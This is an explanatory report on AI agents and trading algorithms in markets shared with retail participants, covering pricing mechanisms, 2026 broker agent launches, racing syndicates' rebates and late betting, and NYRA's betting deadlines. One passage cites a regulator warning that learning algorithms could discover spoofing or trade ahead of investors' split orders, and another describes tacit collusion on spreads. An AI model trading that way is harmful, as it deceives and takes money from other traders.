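# Governing AI agents that trade in markets shared with people

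## What changes when AI agents and people trade in the same market?

Programs have placed orders on stock exchanges and bets at racetracks for decades. In 2026, brokers began connecting a newer kind of program, the AI agent, to ordinary customers' accounts. An AI agent is software built on a learned model that chooses and carries out its own steps towards a goal, including placing orders or bets. The other side of the trade may be a retail participant, a person who trades or bets modest amounts of their own money, usually by hand.

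A trader who knows that something is too cheap will buy it, which pushes the price up towards its real value. Everyone who later relies on that price benefits. But the trader's profit comes from other traders, and an AI agent that is good at this may repeatedly take money from the same retail participants until some of them stop trading.

### Three ways of setting a price

How a person loses to a machine depends partly on how the market sets its price. Stock exchanges use an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and to sell. Suppose sellers offer 100 shares at $10.02 and 200 at $10.05, while the best offer from a buyer is $10.00. Someone who wants 150 shares at once pays $10.02 for the first 100 and $10.05 for the other 50, an average of $10.03. The cheapest offer left is $10.05. Many prediction markets also use order books. Their contracts pay $1 if a stated event happens, so a price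 of 60 cents corresponds roughly to a 60% chance.

Racetracks mostly use a pari-mutuel pool, in which the winners share all the stakes minus the operator's deduction (the takeout). Suppose bettors put $1,000 into a pool, $200 of it on one horse, and the takeout is 20%. If that horse wins, its backers share $800, or $4 for every dollar staked. If somebody adds another $200 on the same horse just before betting closes, the pool instead pays $960 across $400 of winning stakes, or $2.40 per dollar. The early backers expected $4 and cannot withdraw. Nobody in a pool knows the price until betting stops, unlike in an order book, where a completed trade keeps its price.

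An automated market maker, which crypto exchanges often use, replaces the list of offers with a formula, so each trade moves the price without anyone revising an offer. For example, a fund might hold 100 tokens and $100, with a rule that the number of tokens multiplied by the number of dollars must stay at 10,000, ignoring fees. The price starts at $1 a token. A buyer who takes out 20 tokens leaves 80, so the fund must now hold $125. The buyer therefore pays $25, or $1.25 a token, and the next small purchase will cost about $1.56 a token.

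Liquidity is how easily one can trade at once without moving the price. The share buyer above found only moderate liquidity, since an order for 150 shares raised the cheapest offer by three cents. Economists call the sellers who had posted offers and waited makers, and the buyer who accepted those offers a taker. Makers hope to earn the spread, which is the gap between the buying and selling price. Takers pay the spread to trade immediately.

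Price efficiency is how closely a price, or the final odds, matches what the available information implies. Suppose a horse has a 45% chance of winning, and a late bet raises its share of the money wagered from 20% to 33%. The bet makes the odds more accurate, but it also means a smaller payout for earlier backers if the horse wins. Evidence that machines improve prices therefore does not show whether people are better off trading alongside them.

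Adverse selection is the loss from trading with someone who knows more or reacts sooner. A maker who is still offering shares at $10.02 when news makes them worth $10.50 loses 48 cents on each one sold. The people who deposited tokens in the automated market maker can lose money the same way. If the token was already worth $1.56 elsewhere, the buyer got about $31 worth of tokens for $25, at the depositors' expense. Makers who expect such losses widen their spreads, and every taker pays for it, including those who know nothing special. But AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), a study by the Dutch financial markets regulator, points out that makers with better predictive models suffer less adverse selection and can afford narrower spreads. A person who buys a few shares from a machine with such a model may get a better price than a human dealer would have offered.

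### What the program decides for itself

A trading algorithm, commonly called a "bot", is any program that automatically decides on or places orders. These programs differ greatly in how much the person behind them leaves for them to decide.

A fixed-rule trading algorithm decides very little. A programmer might instruct it to sell 1,000 shares an hour until none are left, and to stop if the price falls below $9.50. The person sets the whole strategy, and the program only checks, perhaps thousands of times a second, whether the conditions hold.

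A learning algorithm starts with an objective, such as buying 10,000 shares as cheaply as possible, and a set of permitted actions. It learns from past data or by trial and error which actions serve the objective. People still choose the market, the objective and the data, but the designers may not have foreseen the tactics the algorithm learns.

The agents that brokers now connect are built on language models, and their instructions can be as loose as "find undervalued chip makers and keep my risk low". The agent must then decide what counts as undervalued, what to read, which tools to use, what to buy and when to look again. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) describes a system that breaks a goal into smaller tasks, picks tools, observes the results and revises its approach. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*,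 distinguishes generations of financial AI more by how much of the decision process they automate than by how sophisticated the model is.

Definitions of an AI trading agent vary in how much they require. Aldridge, An and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, expect an agentic trading system to monitor markets continuously, adapt its strategy as conditions change and coordinate with other agents. *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026), from the European Union's securities regulator, ESMA, requires only a large language model with access to outside tools that let it, for example, run code or make trades. ESMA's looser definition fits the products people can buy from brokers, many of which would not meet the stricter one.

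The categories also overlap, since an agent can write a fixed-rule algorithm and leave it running overnight. The language model inside an agent does not usually learn from its own trades the way a learning algorithm does, although it may keep notes and reread them. It typically needs seconds to work through a decision, which is faster than a person reading the news but much slower than high-frequency trading (HFT), the automated trading that depends on reacting within milliseconds or less. Most of the long-run evidence on machines trading against people concerns fixed-rule and learning algorithms, so applying it to agents always involves some guesswork.

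### How far agents have come by late 2026

Retail trading platforms moved quickly in 2026 to let customers trade through AI. In March, eToro began letting customers delegate trades to their own agents within a set budget, according to Finance Magnates' *FCA's Landmark AI Review Lands After the Agents Already Arrived*. On 27 May, the American broker Robinhood (2026) introduced a separate account to which customers can connect an outside agent that places orders without their input on each one. On 25 August, Scalable Capital became the first bank in Europe to let customers trade through outside assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, as PYMNTS's *Retail Investing Opens Up to AI Assistants* (2026) reported.

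By late September more than 150,000 customers had opened agent accounts at Robinhood, about half of one percent of the roughly 29 million customers reported by Roberts (2026) in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*. Roberts also writes that agents were "transacting" nearly 30 million times a day, but Robinhood (2026) said in its announcement that agents *use its tools* that often. A tool use can be a request for market data, so the figure doesn't show how many trades agents made. In the same announcement, Robinhood also promised agents inside its app for customers with no technical skill. Customers will have to approve each trade unless they turn that setting off.

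The chief executive of the broker ThinkMarkets told Adoni (2026), in *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent*, that most customers use its agent connection for analysis, though the trading volume it generates has been rising. Adoni also found that nine of ten major platforms open to agents accept Anthropic's Claude, so many customers' agents may run on the same few models. Charles Schwab has been more cautious. In October it began a limited trial that lets traders connect one AI model that cannot move client funds (EconoTimes, 2026, *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money*). It also blocks agents that try to log in to client accounts without authorization (Cohen, 2026, *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*).

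The figure for financial firms is higher. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 52% of the firms in its survey had adopted agentic AI, made up of 29% that were only running pilots and 23% that had gone further. This figure is harder to interpret because the question covered everything a firm does, from customer service to writing software. About 40% of firms had at least piloted AI of any kind, agentic or not, in trading and portfolio work, compared with 79% in process automation.

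Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in *Agents of change* (2026) that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. Her source was *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by FMSB, an industry-led standards body for wholesale markets, where banks and large funds deal with one another. The practitioners in the review described AI mostly as a component, such as a price-forecasting module, inside larger trading systems that people supervise. They knew of no generative AI that trades directly. These are firms' accounts of their own practice, and a firm with a profitable agent has little reason to publicize it.

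The European figures are similar. Of 836 uses of AI that firms reported to ESMA in the third quarter of 2025, ten were in algorithmic trading and three in high-frequency trading. However, a third of the respondents had ten employees or fewer, and over two-fifths of the answers came from Portugal and Malta, so the survey probably reveals little about the largest trading firms. Earlier trading technology reached professionals long before the public. If these reports are right, AI agents have not followed that order, since the clearest cases of language models placing real orders in 2026 are in retail customers' accounts.

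### Four ways to lose, and one reason to leave

A person can lose to a machine because the machine has better information. The late bettor, for example, had a better estimate of the horse's chances. That advantage didn't depend on speed, because the other bettors would still have had a worse estimate with an hour's notice. The information may also be about the other trader. AFM describes how a learning algorithm could detect that an investor is splitting a large buy order into small pieces, buy ahead of the remaining pieces, and make the investor pay more for them. The algorithm could do this using only the pattern of past orders, without inside information.

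Reacting faster is a separate advantage from forecasting better. Suppose a person offers to sell a contract on a football match for 40 cents, and a goal raises its value to 65 cents. The person sees the goal too and tries to cancel the offer, but a program accepts it first and gains 25 cents. This is called latency arbitrage, which means profiting from an outdated price before the person who posted it can change it. A short delay on incoming orders might give the person time to cancel, but it wouldn't protect them against a better forecaster.

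Trading venues sell or grant other advantages to their largest customers. An exchange may charge them lower fees or rent them space for their computers next to its own, and a racetrack may pay large bettors a rebate on every bet. Suppose a contract worth 61 cents trades at 60. A person who pays a two-cent fee would lose money buying it, while a firm that pays no fee can make a cent on each of 10,000 contracts, even if it is no smarter or faster. The venue created this inequality and could remove it, unlike a difference in skill.

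Another problem is deceit, such as spoofing, in which a trader places orders they mean to cancel in order to mislead others about supply or demand. Someone who wants to sell shares at more than the going rate of $10.02 might post large orders to buy at $10.00. Other traders take these for real demand and raise their bids to $10.04. The spoofer then sells to them and cancels the large orders. AFM warns that a learning algorithm could discover this trick simply because it is profitable, without anyone having intended it.

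In practice, one firm often has several of these advantages at once, such as a better forecast, a faster connection and a lower fee, and it is impossible to tell from its profits alone how much each contributed. The list also leaves out at least one way that traders can overpay. Algorithms may learn that undercutting one another only lowers everyone's profit, and so keep their spreads wide without any agreement or communication. Economists call this tacit collusion, and it harms all kinds of takers, even well-informed ones.

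People who keep losing may leave the market. This can hurt those who stay, because each order moves the price further when there is less liquidity. It can also hurt AI agents, since a skilled trader earns nothing without someone to trade against. If skilled traders then leave too, prices may become less accurate. AFM raises this possibility for large investors, who might split their orders further or move to venues where others cannot see them, but it does not measure the risk.

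Exit is hard to measure because bettors and investors leave for many reasons, and some who leave one market have only moved to another. Leaving also does not always harm the person who leaves. Someone who gives up a losing habit may be better off, even though the venue loses a customer and the remaining traders lose a counterparty.

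## How do racing syndicates profit from rebates and late bets?

Small professional teams called syndicates bet an estimated $2 billion or more a year on American horse races, using programs that find and place the bets automatically. The racing industry calls this computer-assisted wagering (CAW). Industry contracts usually apply the term to customers who place more than six bets a second, according to Scott Daruty, president of the betting company Elite Turf Club, in BloodHorse's *Elite Turf Club President on Computer-Assisted Wagering*.

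Besides their speed advantage, many syndicates receive a betting rebate, which pays a large bettor back a percentage of the amount bet, win or lose. If the rebate is big enough, a syndicate can lose a little on its bets and still make a profit.

### From a forecast to thousands of bets

A syndicate first needs its own estimate of each horse's chance of winning. Bolton and Chapman (1986) published an early method in *Searching for Positive Returns at the Track*. They scored each horse with a weighted sum of facts about the horse, the jockey and the race, and estimated the weights from the results of 200 races. They then turned the scores into chances with a formula called a multinomial logit, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total for the field. A horse's chance therefore depends on its rivals, and all the chances add up to 100%.

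William Benter, who ran a betting syndicate in Hong Kong, combined a model's estimates of each horse's chances with the chances implied by the public's bets. *Computer Based Horse Race Handicapping and Wagering Systems* (Benter, 2008), first published in 1994, describes the method. Benter raised the two estimates to separate powers, multiplied them, and rescaled the results to add up to 100%. He used past races to set the powers, which determined how much weight each estimate got. A horse with a 40% chance in the model but only 14% of the money bet might come out at 28%. Combining the estimates helps because some bettors know things that are missing from the data, such as that a horse looks unwell, so a horse that seems a huge bargain based on the model alone often isn't one. Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Gambler Who Cracked the Horse-Racing Code* estimated that Benter's approach eventually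 earned close to a billion dollars.

The program then reads the pool to see what each horse would pay. In a pari-mutuel pool, every dollar bet on the winner receives

(1 − takeout) × pool ÷ amount bet on the winner

Without a rebate, a bet is worth making if the horse's chance of winning multiplied by this payout is more than $1. But the pool and the amount on each horse keep changing until betting closes. Gramm and McKinney (2009) studied 1,644 American races in *The effect of late money on betting market efficiency* and found that almost 40% of the money arrived in the last minute. The odds on the screen are a poor guide to the payout, so the program has to predict the final odds.

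Some clues to the final odds are public. Bets on the winners of several races in a row close before the first of those races, so they show early which horses the big bettors like. The Thoroughbred Idea Foundation, a think tank that campaigns for betting reform, gave the example of a horse at 7-1 in the win pool that was already a 2-1 favorite in those closed bets. Its win odds will probably fall. The program must also allow for its own bet, which lowers the payout on the horse it backs.

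Finally, the program sends the bets, many of them on combinations of horses. In a ten-horse race, there are 5,040 ways to choose the first four finishers in order, each with its own odds. AmTote runs the computers that add up bets and calculate odds (the "tote"). It can process up to 2,000 bets a second from one client, according to Elite Turf Club's *Public Questions Regarding Computer Assisted Wagering* (2024), a letter to California's racing regulator. At that rate, a syndicate could bet on every combination in about two and a half seconds. The Thoroughbred Idea Foundation found that a smaller bettor may need minutes to upload bets that a syndicate places in a fraction of a second. Speed matters less in the win pool, where Daruty says each syndicate typically backs only two or three horses.

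A bettor who waits until the last seconds risks a rival betting on the same horse first and lowering its odds. The main reason to wait is that an early bet reveals what the bettor knows and lets others copy it. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2003) compared these two effects in *Late Informed Betting and the Favorite-Longshot Bias*. In their model, when informed bettors are each too small to move the odds, hiding information matters more than betting before rivals, so they all bet at the last moment. Syndicates are large enough to move the odds, so they have to consider both effects. They also learn more about the final pool the longer they wait.

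### What a late bet does to everyone else

Suppose a win pool holds $100,000, including $14,000 on one horse, and the takeout is 16%. If the horse wins, each dollar bet on it pays 0.84 × $100,000 ÷ $14,000, or $6.00. If another $14,000 is bet on the horse just before betting closes, the payout falls to 0.84 × $114,000 ÷ $28,000, or $3.42.

If the horse wins 28% of the time, a dollar bet on it is worth an average of $1.68 before the late bet and about 96 cents after it. Everyone who backed the horse now expects to lose 4.2% before rebates, but a late bettor with an 8% rebate expects to gain 3.8%. On a $14,000 bet, the expected loss is about $590 and the rebate is $1,120. A retail bettor whose AI agent made the same forecast and placed the same bet at the same moment would still lose 4.2% on average, because retail bettors get no rebate.

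A single syndicate would stop well before $14,000, since each extra dollar lowers the payout on its earlier ones. In this example, its expected profit peaks at a bet of about $6,300. Late bets totaling $14,000 are more likely to come from several syndicates that like the same horse. If they bet until no profit was left, they would stop at a total of about $12,400 without rebates, and the horse's other backers would break even. With an 8% rebate, they would stop at about $15,500. The rebate therefore makes it profitable for syndicates to keep betting after the horse has become a bad bet for everybody else.

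The late bet helps people who backed other horses, because they share a bigger pool if one of their horses wins. Before the late $14,000 arrived, the people already in the pool could expect to get back $84,000 in total. Afterwards they could expect about $82,400, with the horse's early backers expecting about $10,100 less and the backers of other horses about $8,500 more. Most of the harm falls on retail bettors skilled enough to have spotted the same bargain. Bill Nader, who heads the association of California racehorse owners, expressed a similar worry to Ross (2023), a reporter for *Thoroughbred Daily News*. He was less concerned about casual bettors than about regular customers just below the syndicates in skill and spending.

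### Where the rebate comes from

When a betting company takes bets on a track's races, it pays that track a "host fee" on every dollar. A CAW platform can return most of the remaining takeout to its customers. Thoroughbred Daily News' *Computer Assisted Wagering* gives the example of a 20% takeout and fees of 7%, which leave up to 13% for the rebate. With the full 13% rebate, a syndicate that wins back 92 cents of each dollar it bets would make a 5% profit. CAW host fees at leading tracks usually run from 6% to 8%, according to the same article. Ross, citing the *Financial Times*, put rebates at around 10%.

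Retail bettors pay for the rebate indirectly, through the lower odds that the extra betting causes. The rebate itself comes from the operator's deduction on the syndicates' own bets. In the example above, the operator deducts $2,240 from the syndicates' $14,000 and returns half of that deduction to them.

Rebates vary widely between types of bet. California's takeout on win bets is 15.43%, close to the 16% in the example. But Santa Anita, a track near Los Angeles, charges CAW platforms 11.75% on win bets, which leaves less than 4% for rebates and other costs. An 8% rebate would be possible only at a track with lower fees. The takeout on Del Mar's late pick five, a bet on the winners of five races in a row, is 23.68%, so a 7% fee would leave more than 16%. Syndicates bet more heavily in such pools. The Thoroughbred Idea Foundation calculated from state data that the largest accounts at two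 CAW platforms supplied about 14% of Del Mar's win betting in 2022, but 38% of its pick-five betting. Larger rebates are one likely reason. Another is that these bets involve thousands of combinations, which favors anyone with a fast computer and a good model.

Some syndicates would make money without any rebate. Thoroughbred Daily News saw betting reports in which some of Elite's customers won back more than 105% of their stakes in some pools before rebates.

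How much this costs other bettors depends on the syndicates' share of the pool and how much they win back per dollar bet. Elite Turf Club worked through an example where syndicates supply 20% of a $100,000 pool, the takeout is 20%, and the syndicates win back 90 cents per dollar. They collect $18,000 of the $80,000 paid out. The other bettors, who staked $80,000, share the remaining $62,000, so they lose 22.5% of their money instead of 20%. If the syndicates supplied 30% of the pool, the others would lose about 24.3%. If the syndicates supplied 20% but won back 105 cents per dollar, the others would lose about 26.3%.

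The only long-run figure for real retail customers comes from Daruty. He told BloodHorse that customers of XpressBet, a large retail betting site with the same majority owner as Elite, were winning back 1.6% less than ten years earlier. He considers this consistent with the 2.5-point cost in Elite's example, since syndicates were already active then. However, the average excludes customers who lost heavily and quit, which may make the change look smaller than it was. The interviewer pointed out that people betting at the track during Churchill Downs' September meeting had lost more than 28% of their stakes. Daruty replied that they were mostly casual racegoers who would have done badly anyway.

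### A few bettors, and the tracks that own their platforms

Nobody publishes a complete count of computer-assisted wagering (CAW) in the United States. Thoroughbred Daily News' *State of the Industry* puts it at 20% to 30% of handle, the total amount bet. *The Great Contraction*, published on the opinion site Past the Wire, estimates 30% to 35%. *Though slight, betting handled declined once again in 2025* (Hegarty, 2026) reports that $11.03 billion was bet on US Thoroughbred races in 2025, and 20% to 30% of that would be about $2.2 billion to $3.3 billion.

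California has disclosed more than other states. Elite's share of betting on California races rose from about 3% in 2007 to roughly 30% in 2021, according to the *Financial Times* analysis that Ross described, and two accounts placed most of Elite's bets. Elite says it has 12 to 20 customers at a time and requires each to bet at least $20 million a year.

One of those customers, known only as Elite 17, bet more than $650 million on American races through Elite in 2023. At Del Mar, Elite 17 accounted for 36% of the betting through Elite in 2021 and nearly 47% in 2023. In 2024 it accounted for 46%, or $63.4 million of $138.1 million, according to Thoroughbred Daily News' *Update on CAW in California*.

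In 2023, Elite 17 also got a discount from Del Mar. It paid the track a large sum in advance, and the track then charged it a host fee of little more than half the usual CAW rate. Thoroughbred Daily News found that, counting the advance payment, Elite 17 paid about one percentage point less than its rivals, a big advantage for a bettor whose profit margin may be only a few percent. Another large customer, Elite 2, reportedly turned down similar terms, and its betting at Del Mar fell from about $45 million in 2021 to about $13 million in 2023. Nader called the arrangement the wrong deal. These details came from leaked reports and unnamed sources because California's regulator had stopped publishing figures for individual accounts in 2022.

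Racetrack companies own the best-known platforms. The Stronach Group, which owns Santa Anita, holds 80% of Elite, and the New York Racing Association (NYRA) holds the other 20%. Churchill Downs, which stages the Kentucky Derby, owns a rival platform, Velocity. Stronach also owns AmTote. Churchill Downs and NYRA have jointly owned AmTote's competitor, United Tote. In July 2026, Churchill Downs agreed to buy NYRA's 49%, according to *Churchill Downs Incorporated buys back 49% stake in United Tote* (Dawson, 2026).

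The same company may run the betting pool, set the syndicates' fees, and keep the records of when each bet arrived. This creates a conflict of interest, because the company earns more in the short run when the syndicates bet more. Its retail customers lose money to the syndicates and have to trust the company to limit syndicate betting.

Daruty rejects this criticism. At a California hearing covered in TrueNicks' *Balance Between CAW, Retail Market Sought in California*, he said that ownership gives tracks a direct relationship with their biggest customers, and that Elite makes at most about one percent on each bet. He told BloodHorse that the tracks now give every CAW customer a unique code, which lets them follow betting that was once spread across many companies. He saw no need for more independent oversight but did not object to it. Outsiders would need the access that such oversight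 provides to check most of these claims. Conneller (2026) reported in *Churchill Downs, NYRA Fight ‘Rigged’ Horse Betting Pools RICO Lawsuit* that Churchill Downs and NYRA are also fighting a racketeering lawsuit over their treatment of the syndicates.

### Does late money make the odds more accurate?

A late bet on an underrated horse makes the odds more accurate, and research suggests that late money as a whole does the same. In *Late Money and Betting Market Efficiency*, Gramm, McKinney and Parker (2019) examined all 14,854 Thoroughbred races run in Australia in 2006. They compared the last odds displayed before each race with the final odds, and both with how often the horses won.

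| Horse's rank in the betting | Chance implied by last displayed odds | Chance implied by final odds | Races actually won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorite | 29.65% | 31.50% | 32.59% |
| Second favorite | 18.19% | 19.42% | 19.63% |
| Fifth favorite | 8.23% | 7.78% | 7.33% |
| Tenth favorite | 1.96% | 1.54% | 1.30% |

Late money moved the odds in the right direction for nine of the first ten ranks. The exception was the third favorite, where the difference was too small to be meaningful. The final odds still overstated the chances of long shots and understated those of favorites.

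Ottaviani and Sørensen suggest that the remaining error arises when many informed bettors back the same horse just as betting closes. Each learns from the others' bets that the horse is even better than they had thought, but it is too late to bet more. On a stock exchange, traders could keep buying until the price caught up.

Newer evidence supports this account. Hanyu, Ishii and colleagues (2025), in *Are Final Market Prices Sufficient for Information Aggregation?*, studied Japan's main races from 2004 to 2023, in which nearly half the money arrived in the last five minutes. Among horses with similar final odds, those whose odds had fallen in the last five minutes gave better returns. A 10% fall was associated with a return about 3.4 yen higher per 100 yen bet. The late bettors were right about which horses to back, but the odds still hadn't fallen enough to reflect the horses' chances of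 winning. Falls in earlier five-minute periods didn't predict higher returns.

None of these studies identifies who placed the late bets. Some came from ordinary people, and late bettors may do better partly because they have seen the horses on the track. The results show that late bets as a whole are well informed, but not that syndicates make the odds accurate. Gramm is also a professional bettor, although he does not bet through a CAW platform and has criticized the tracks' deals with syndicates.

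The improvement also comes too late for anyone to use. A more accurate share price can guide the next investor, but nobody can bet at a racetrack's final odds once they are known. Bettors have to rely on the odds displayed beforehand, and late money makes those less reliable. On Kentucky Derby day in 2026, T O Elvis entered the gate at 11-1 in another race on the card, dropped to 5-1 while the horses were running, and won. Saratoga Living attributed the drop to syndicates. A winning $10 bet returns $120 at 11-1 but only $60 at 5-1. In one week of May 2023, the Thoroughbred Idea Foundation found three pools at different tracks in which between 56% and 71% of the money arrived only in the last seconds.

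When the odds change during a race, many bettors suspect that bets were placed after the start. Elite Turf Club denies this and attributes the changes to a delay in displaying the odds. The tote needs three to five seconds to collect the last bets from around the world and another ten to twelve to calculate the odds, so the final odds appear well after the horses have left the gate.

### The platforms' defense

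Elite argues in its defense that retail bettors also bet late and move the odds. In a sample of races at Santa Anita, syndicates placed about 43% of the money bet into the win pool in the last minute, and Elite concluded that other bettors must have caused 57% of the late odds changes. Over the year to June 2025, syndicates placed an average of 30% of the last-minute money.

Late money changes the odds only if bettors spread it across the horses differently from the money already in the pool, so that conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose $20,000 of late retail money enters the $100,000 pool in the earlier example, and 14% of it goes on the horse, as before. The horse still pays $6.00. A much smaller sum from syndicates that all like the same horse would move the odds more. Daruty has better evidence from autumn 2025, when a time limit kept almost all of Elite's money out of Santa Anita's win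 pool. In 15% of races, the winner's odds still fell by at least 10% in the last 30 seconds, so syndicates cannot be the only cause.

The platforms also argue that syndicates make the pools bigger. A bigger pool helps people who bet thousands of dollars, because a large bet then reduces its own payout less. It does little for someone betting $20, whose bet would lower the payout in the example by less than a cent per dollar.

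Retail bettors may benefit more from what syndicates contribute to purses, the prize money that attracts horses to a track. California's tracks, unlike those in some other states, have no casino income to pay for purses. Elite Turf Club says that about 4% of every CAW dollar bet at Santa Anita and Del Mar goes to purses, more than the tracks get from bets placed at many casinos and out-of-state betting shops. Critics instead compare syndicates with ordinary Californian bettors, who contribute more per dollar. On that comparison, purses lose money if syndicate bets replace retail bets, so syndicates help only if their bets are additional.

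At Del Mar, growth in syndicates' betting did not make up for the decline in other betting. The Thoroughbred Idea Foundation compared 2018 with 2022, adjusting for inflation and the number of races. Betting by customers of the two CAW platforms grew by at least 23% in nine of eleven types of pool, while betting by everyone else fell in nine of eleven. Purse money from betting fell by 14.9% per race. This does not prove that syndicates drove people away. In its report for 2025, the Illinois Racing Board noted that some bettors say they have cut back or stopped because of CAW, but also pointed to competition from sports betting.

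Daruty doubts that removing the syndicates would help retail bettors much. He compares retail bettors to weak poker players, who would keep losing to the next-best player if the best one left the table. This is plausible if the syndicates win through skill, but the next-best bettor might not have a rebate or be able to place 2,000 bets a second.

Both sides accept that syndicates need retail bettors, whose money they win. Nader told Ross that most people in the industry would limit the syndicates' share to about 25% of the money bet. Daruty said he would start to worry at 30%, and has since described 20% as a good level for his company's tracks. Both gave their professional judgment, and neither cited a measurement of the share at which retail bettors start to leave.

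## What happened when racetracks restricted the syndicates?

Since 2021, racetracks in New York and California have set deadlines after which syndicates can no longer bet at full speed. NYRA, which runs Saratoga, Aqueduct and Belmont Park in New York, has gone furthest. In February 2026 it extended its limits to nearly all its betting pools. After that, the odds moved much less just before races, and the syndicates bet far less. It is harder to tell whether ordinary bettors lost less money.

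### Deadlines for the fastest bettors

NYRA set its first limit, on win bets, in July 2021. CAW bettors must stop betting in the win pool when the countdown to the race reaches "two minutes to post". That leaves more than two minutes before the race starts, because the display changes from two minutes to one with 1:59 left, and the horses still have to enter the starting gate after the countdown ends. TrueNicks' *NYRA Seeing Reduced Volatility in Late Odds Changes* (2026) estimated that a one-minute deadline gives retail bettors about three minutes alone in the pool, and the win-pool deadline falls a minute earlier.

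Del Mar first tried to persuade syndicates to place their win bets sooner. In July 2025, after several dramatic late odds changes in seven days of racing, it adopted NYRA's win-pool deadline. In one race, a horse called Nanci Griffith won after its odds dropped from 18-1 to 6-1 in the last update. TrueNicks' *Del Mar to Close Win Pool to CAW* (2025) reports a calculation by the economist Marshall Gramm that 15% of Del Mar's win betting that summer arrived in the last update, down from 16.1% a year earlier. The outcry therefore followed a few striking races rather than any growth in the share of money bet late. Santa Anita also introduced a two-minute deadline in 2025.

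These deadlines covered only win bets, although syndicates bet more heavily on combinations of horses. On 5 February 2026, NYRA extended its limits to nearly all its other pools, starting at one minute to post. Syndicates may still bet after the deadline, but only at six bets a second or less. Hegarty (2026), in *NYRA sets date for implementation of further computer-assisted wagering restrictions*, described this rate as the most a sophisticated bettor can manage with generally available tools. Since CAW means betting faster than that, a ban on it limits the speed of betting but not the size of each bet.

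A speed limit restricts some bets much more than others. A ten-horse race has 90 possible exactas, which are bets on the first two finishers in order. At six bets a second, a syndicate could cover them all in 15 seconds. Covering all 5,040 possible orders of the first four finishers would take 14 minutes, far longer than the syndicate has.

Pat Cummings, who has campaigned for retail bettors, asked at an industry conference in December 2025 what would stop a syndicate from betting huge sums on exactas within the limit. Daruty, of Elite Turf Club, agreed that large bets would still be possible but did not think this made the policy a failure, according to TrueNicks' *NYRA to Throttle CAW in Most Pools Minute Before Post* (2025).

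NYRA also reserves two pools for retail bettors, the late pick five and the pick six (a similar bet on six races). Syndicates may still bet on the early pick five, which covers the first five races of the day. Comparing payouts in the two pick-five pools would be a good way to measure the syndicates' effect, since the type of bet and the day are the same. The results NYRA announced in May did not include this comparison.

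### Did the odds become steadier?

To measure the effect of the February rule, NYRA developed a volatility score with the Thoroughbred Racing Protective Bureau, which belongs to an association of racetracks. The score is based on the average change in odds across all the horses in a race. The score averaged 5.95 in NYRA's exacta pools in January and 2.59 from 11 February to 25 May, a fall of 56%.

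This is a before-and-after comparison by the company that made the rule. The baseline is a single winter month, and NYRA did not compare its scores with a track that had no such rule. If the pools were smaller in January than in spring, for example, each late bet would have moved the odds less in spring even without the rule.

The timing makes the result more convincing. Two races scored above 12 on the day before the rule took effect, but TrueNicks reported that the score had consistently stayed under 3 since then. A seasonal change would probably have been more gradual. NYRA had also announced the rule in December, so it was not reacting to an unusually bad January. Del Mar, by contrast, acted right after a bad week, so its odds might have settled down somewhat without a new rule.

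Gramm studied win pools and found that late swings became much rarer at NYRA, Del Mar and Santa Anita after they set deadlines. He also found that swings were much more common at Churchill Downs, Keeneland and Gulfstream Park, which had no deadlines. Tracks differ in other ways too, but this comparison doesn't depend on NYRA's score or on one January, so the deadlines probably did make the odds steadier.

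Steadier odds do not necessarily reduce bettors' losses. In the previous section's example, late bets cut a horse's payout from $6.00 to $3.42 per dollar. If the syndicates had bet three minutes earlier, people who had not yet bet could have seen the lower payout and kept their money, but those who had already backed the horse would still have been paid only $3.42 if it won. The syndicates would also have kept their rebates and their better forecasts.

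NYRA's chief executive, David O'Rourke, said that who wins is "not really in our purview". The May results did not show how much retail bettors were winning back, or how closely the final odds matched the horses' real chances. Late money tends to make the odds more accurate, so the rule may have made them slightly less accurate.

### Who replaced the syndicates' money?

Syndicates placed 20% to 22% of the money bet with NYRA before the February rule, and 12% to 13% by late May. If everyone else had bet as much as before, this would mean the syndicates had cut their betting by almost half and the total amount bet had fallen by about 10%.

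About 20 CAW customers had been betting with NYRA, and much of the decline came from two who left, according to Past the Wire's *CAW Handle Fell. Retail Handle Rose. Saratoga Set a Record* (2026). The rule let the others keep betting slowly, but their programs work best at the last moment, as Hegarty noted, so they had a reason to bet less.

NYRA's officials acknowledged in May that retail bettors had not made up the difference. TrueNicks' *NYRA CEO Pleased With Numbers for 'Longest' Spa Meet* (2026) confirmed that handle was lower at first but gave no figure. The rule's effect on handle would be hard to isolate because the weather and the number of races change from year to year. NYRA's handle per racing day was also already falling before the rule, by 3.9% in 2025, according to the Daily Racing Form.

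The summer results were better. The table compares betting in 2026 with the same periods of 2025. The figures come from TDN's *CAW Play Plummets at Belmont Festival, But Total Handle Still Rises* (2026), Angst (2026) in *Dollars & Sense*, and Past the Wire.

| Period in 2026 | Syndicates | Other bettors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belmont Stakes festival, five days | −44.7% | +12.7% | +1.1% |
| Saratoga, 3–5 July | −40% | +13.8% | +1.7% |
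| Saratoga, first half of the meeting | −29% | +6.8% | −0.4% |
| Saratoga, whole meeting | about −29% | up | +3.5% |

In the first half of the Saratoga meeting, syndicates bet $27.9 million less than a year earlier, but retail bettors replaced nearly all of that money by betting $26.1 million more. Bets over the whole meeting totaled a record $905 million.

That final total is hard to reconcile with the other numbers. If syndicates placed about a fifth of the bets in 2025 and then cut their betting by 29%, everyone else would have had to bet almost 12% more to raise the total by 3.5%, but O'Rourke said retail betting grew only 6%. He may have meant the year as a whole, or the comparison with 2025 may not have covered exactly the same days.

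Betting on American races overall fell by 4.52% in the first half of 2026 (Angst) and by 6% in August (Pilling, 2026, *US racing wagers decline by 6% in August*). Betting at Saratoga grew, but some of that growth may have come from people who would otherwise have bet on other tracks, and O'Rourke also credited good weather. Saratoga is NYRA's most popular meeting, so these results may not apply to an ordinary winter weekday.

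It is also unclear whom NYRA counts as a retail bettor. Its officials said that "quite a number" of CAW customers kept betting after the deadline at the permitted speed. Past the Wire asked whether NYRA counts those slower bets as retail. If it does, some of the apparent growth in retail betting is syndicate money. That could explain why the gains and losses nearly matched in the first half of the Saratoga meeting, but not an increase in total betting.

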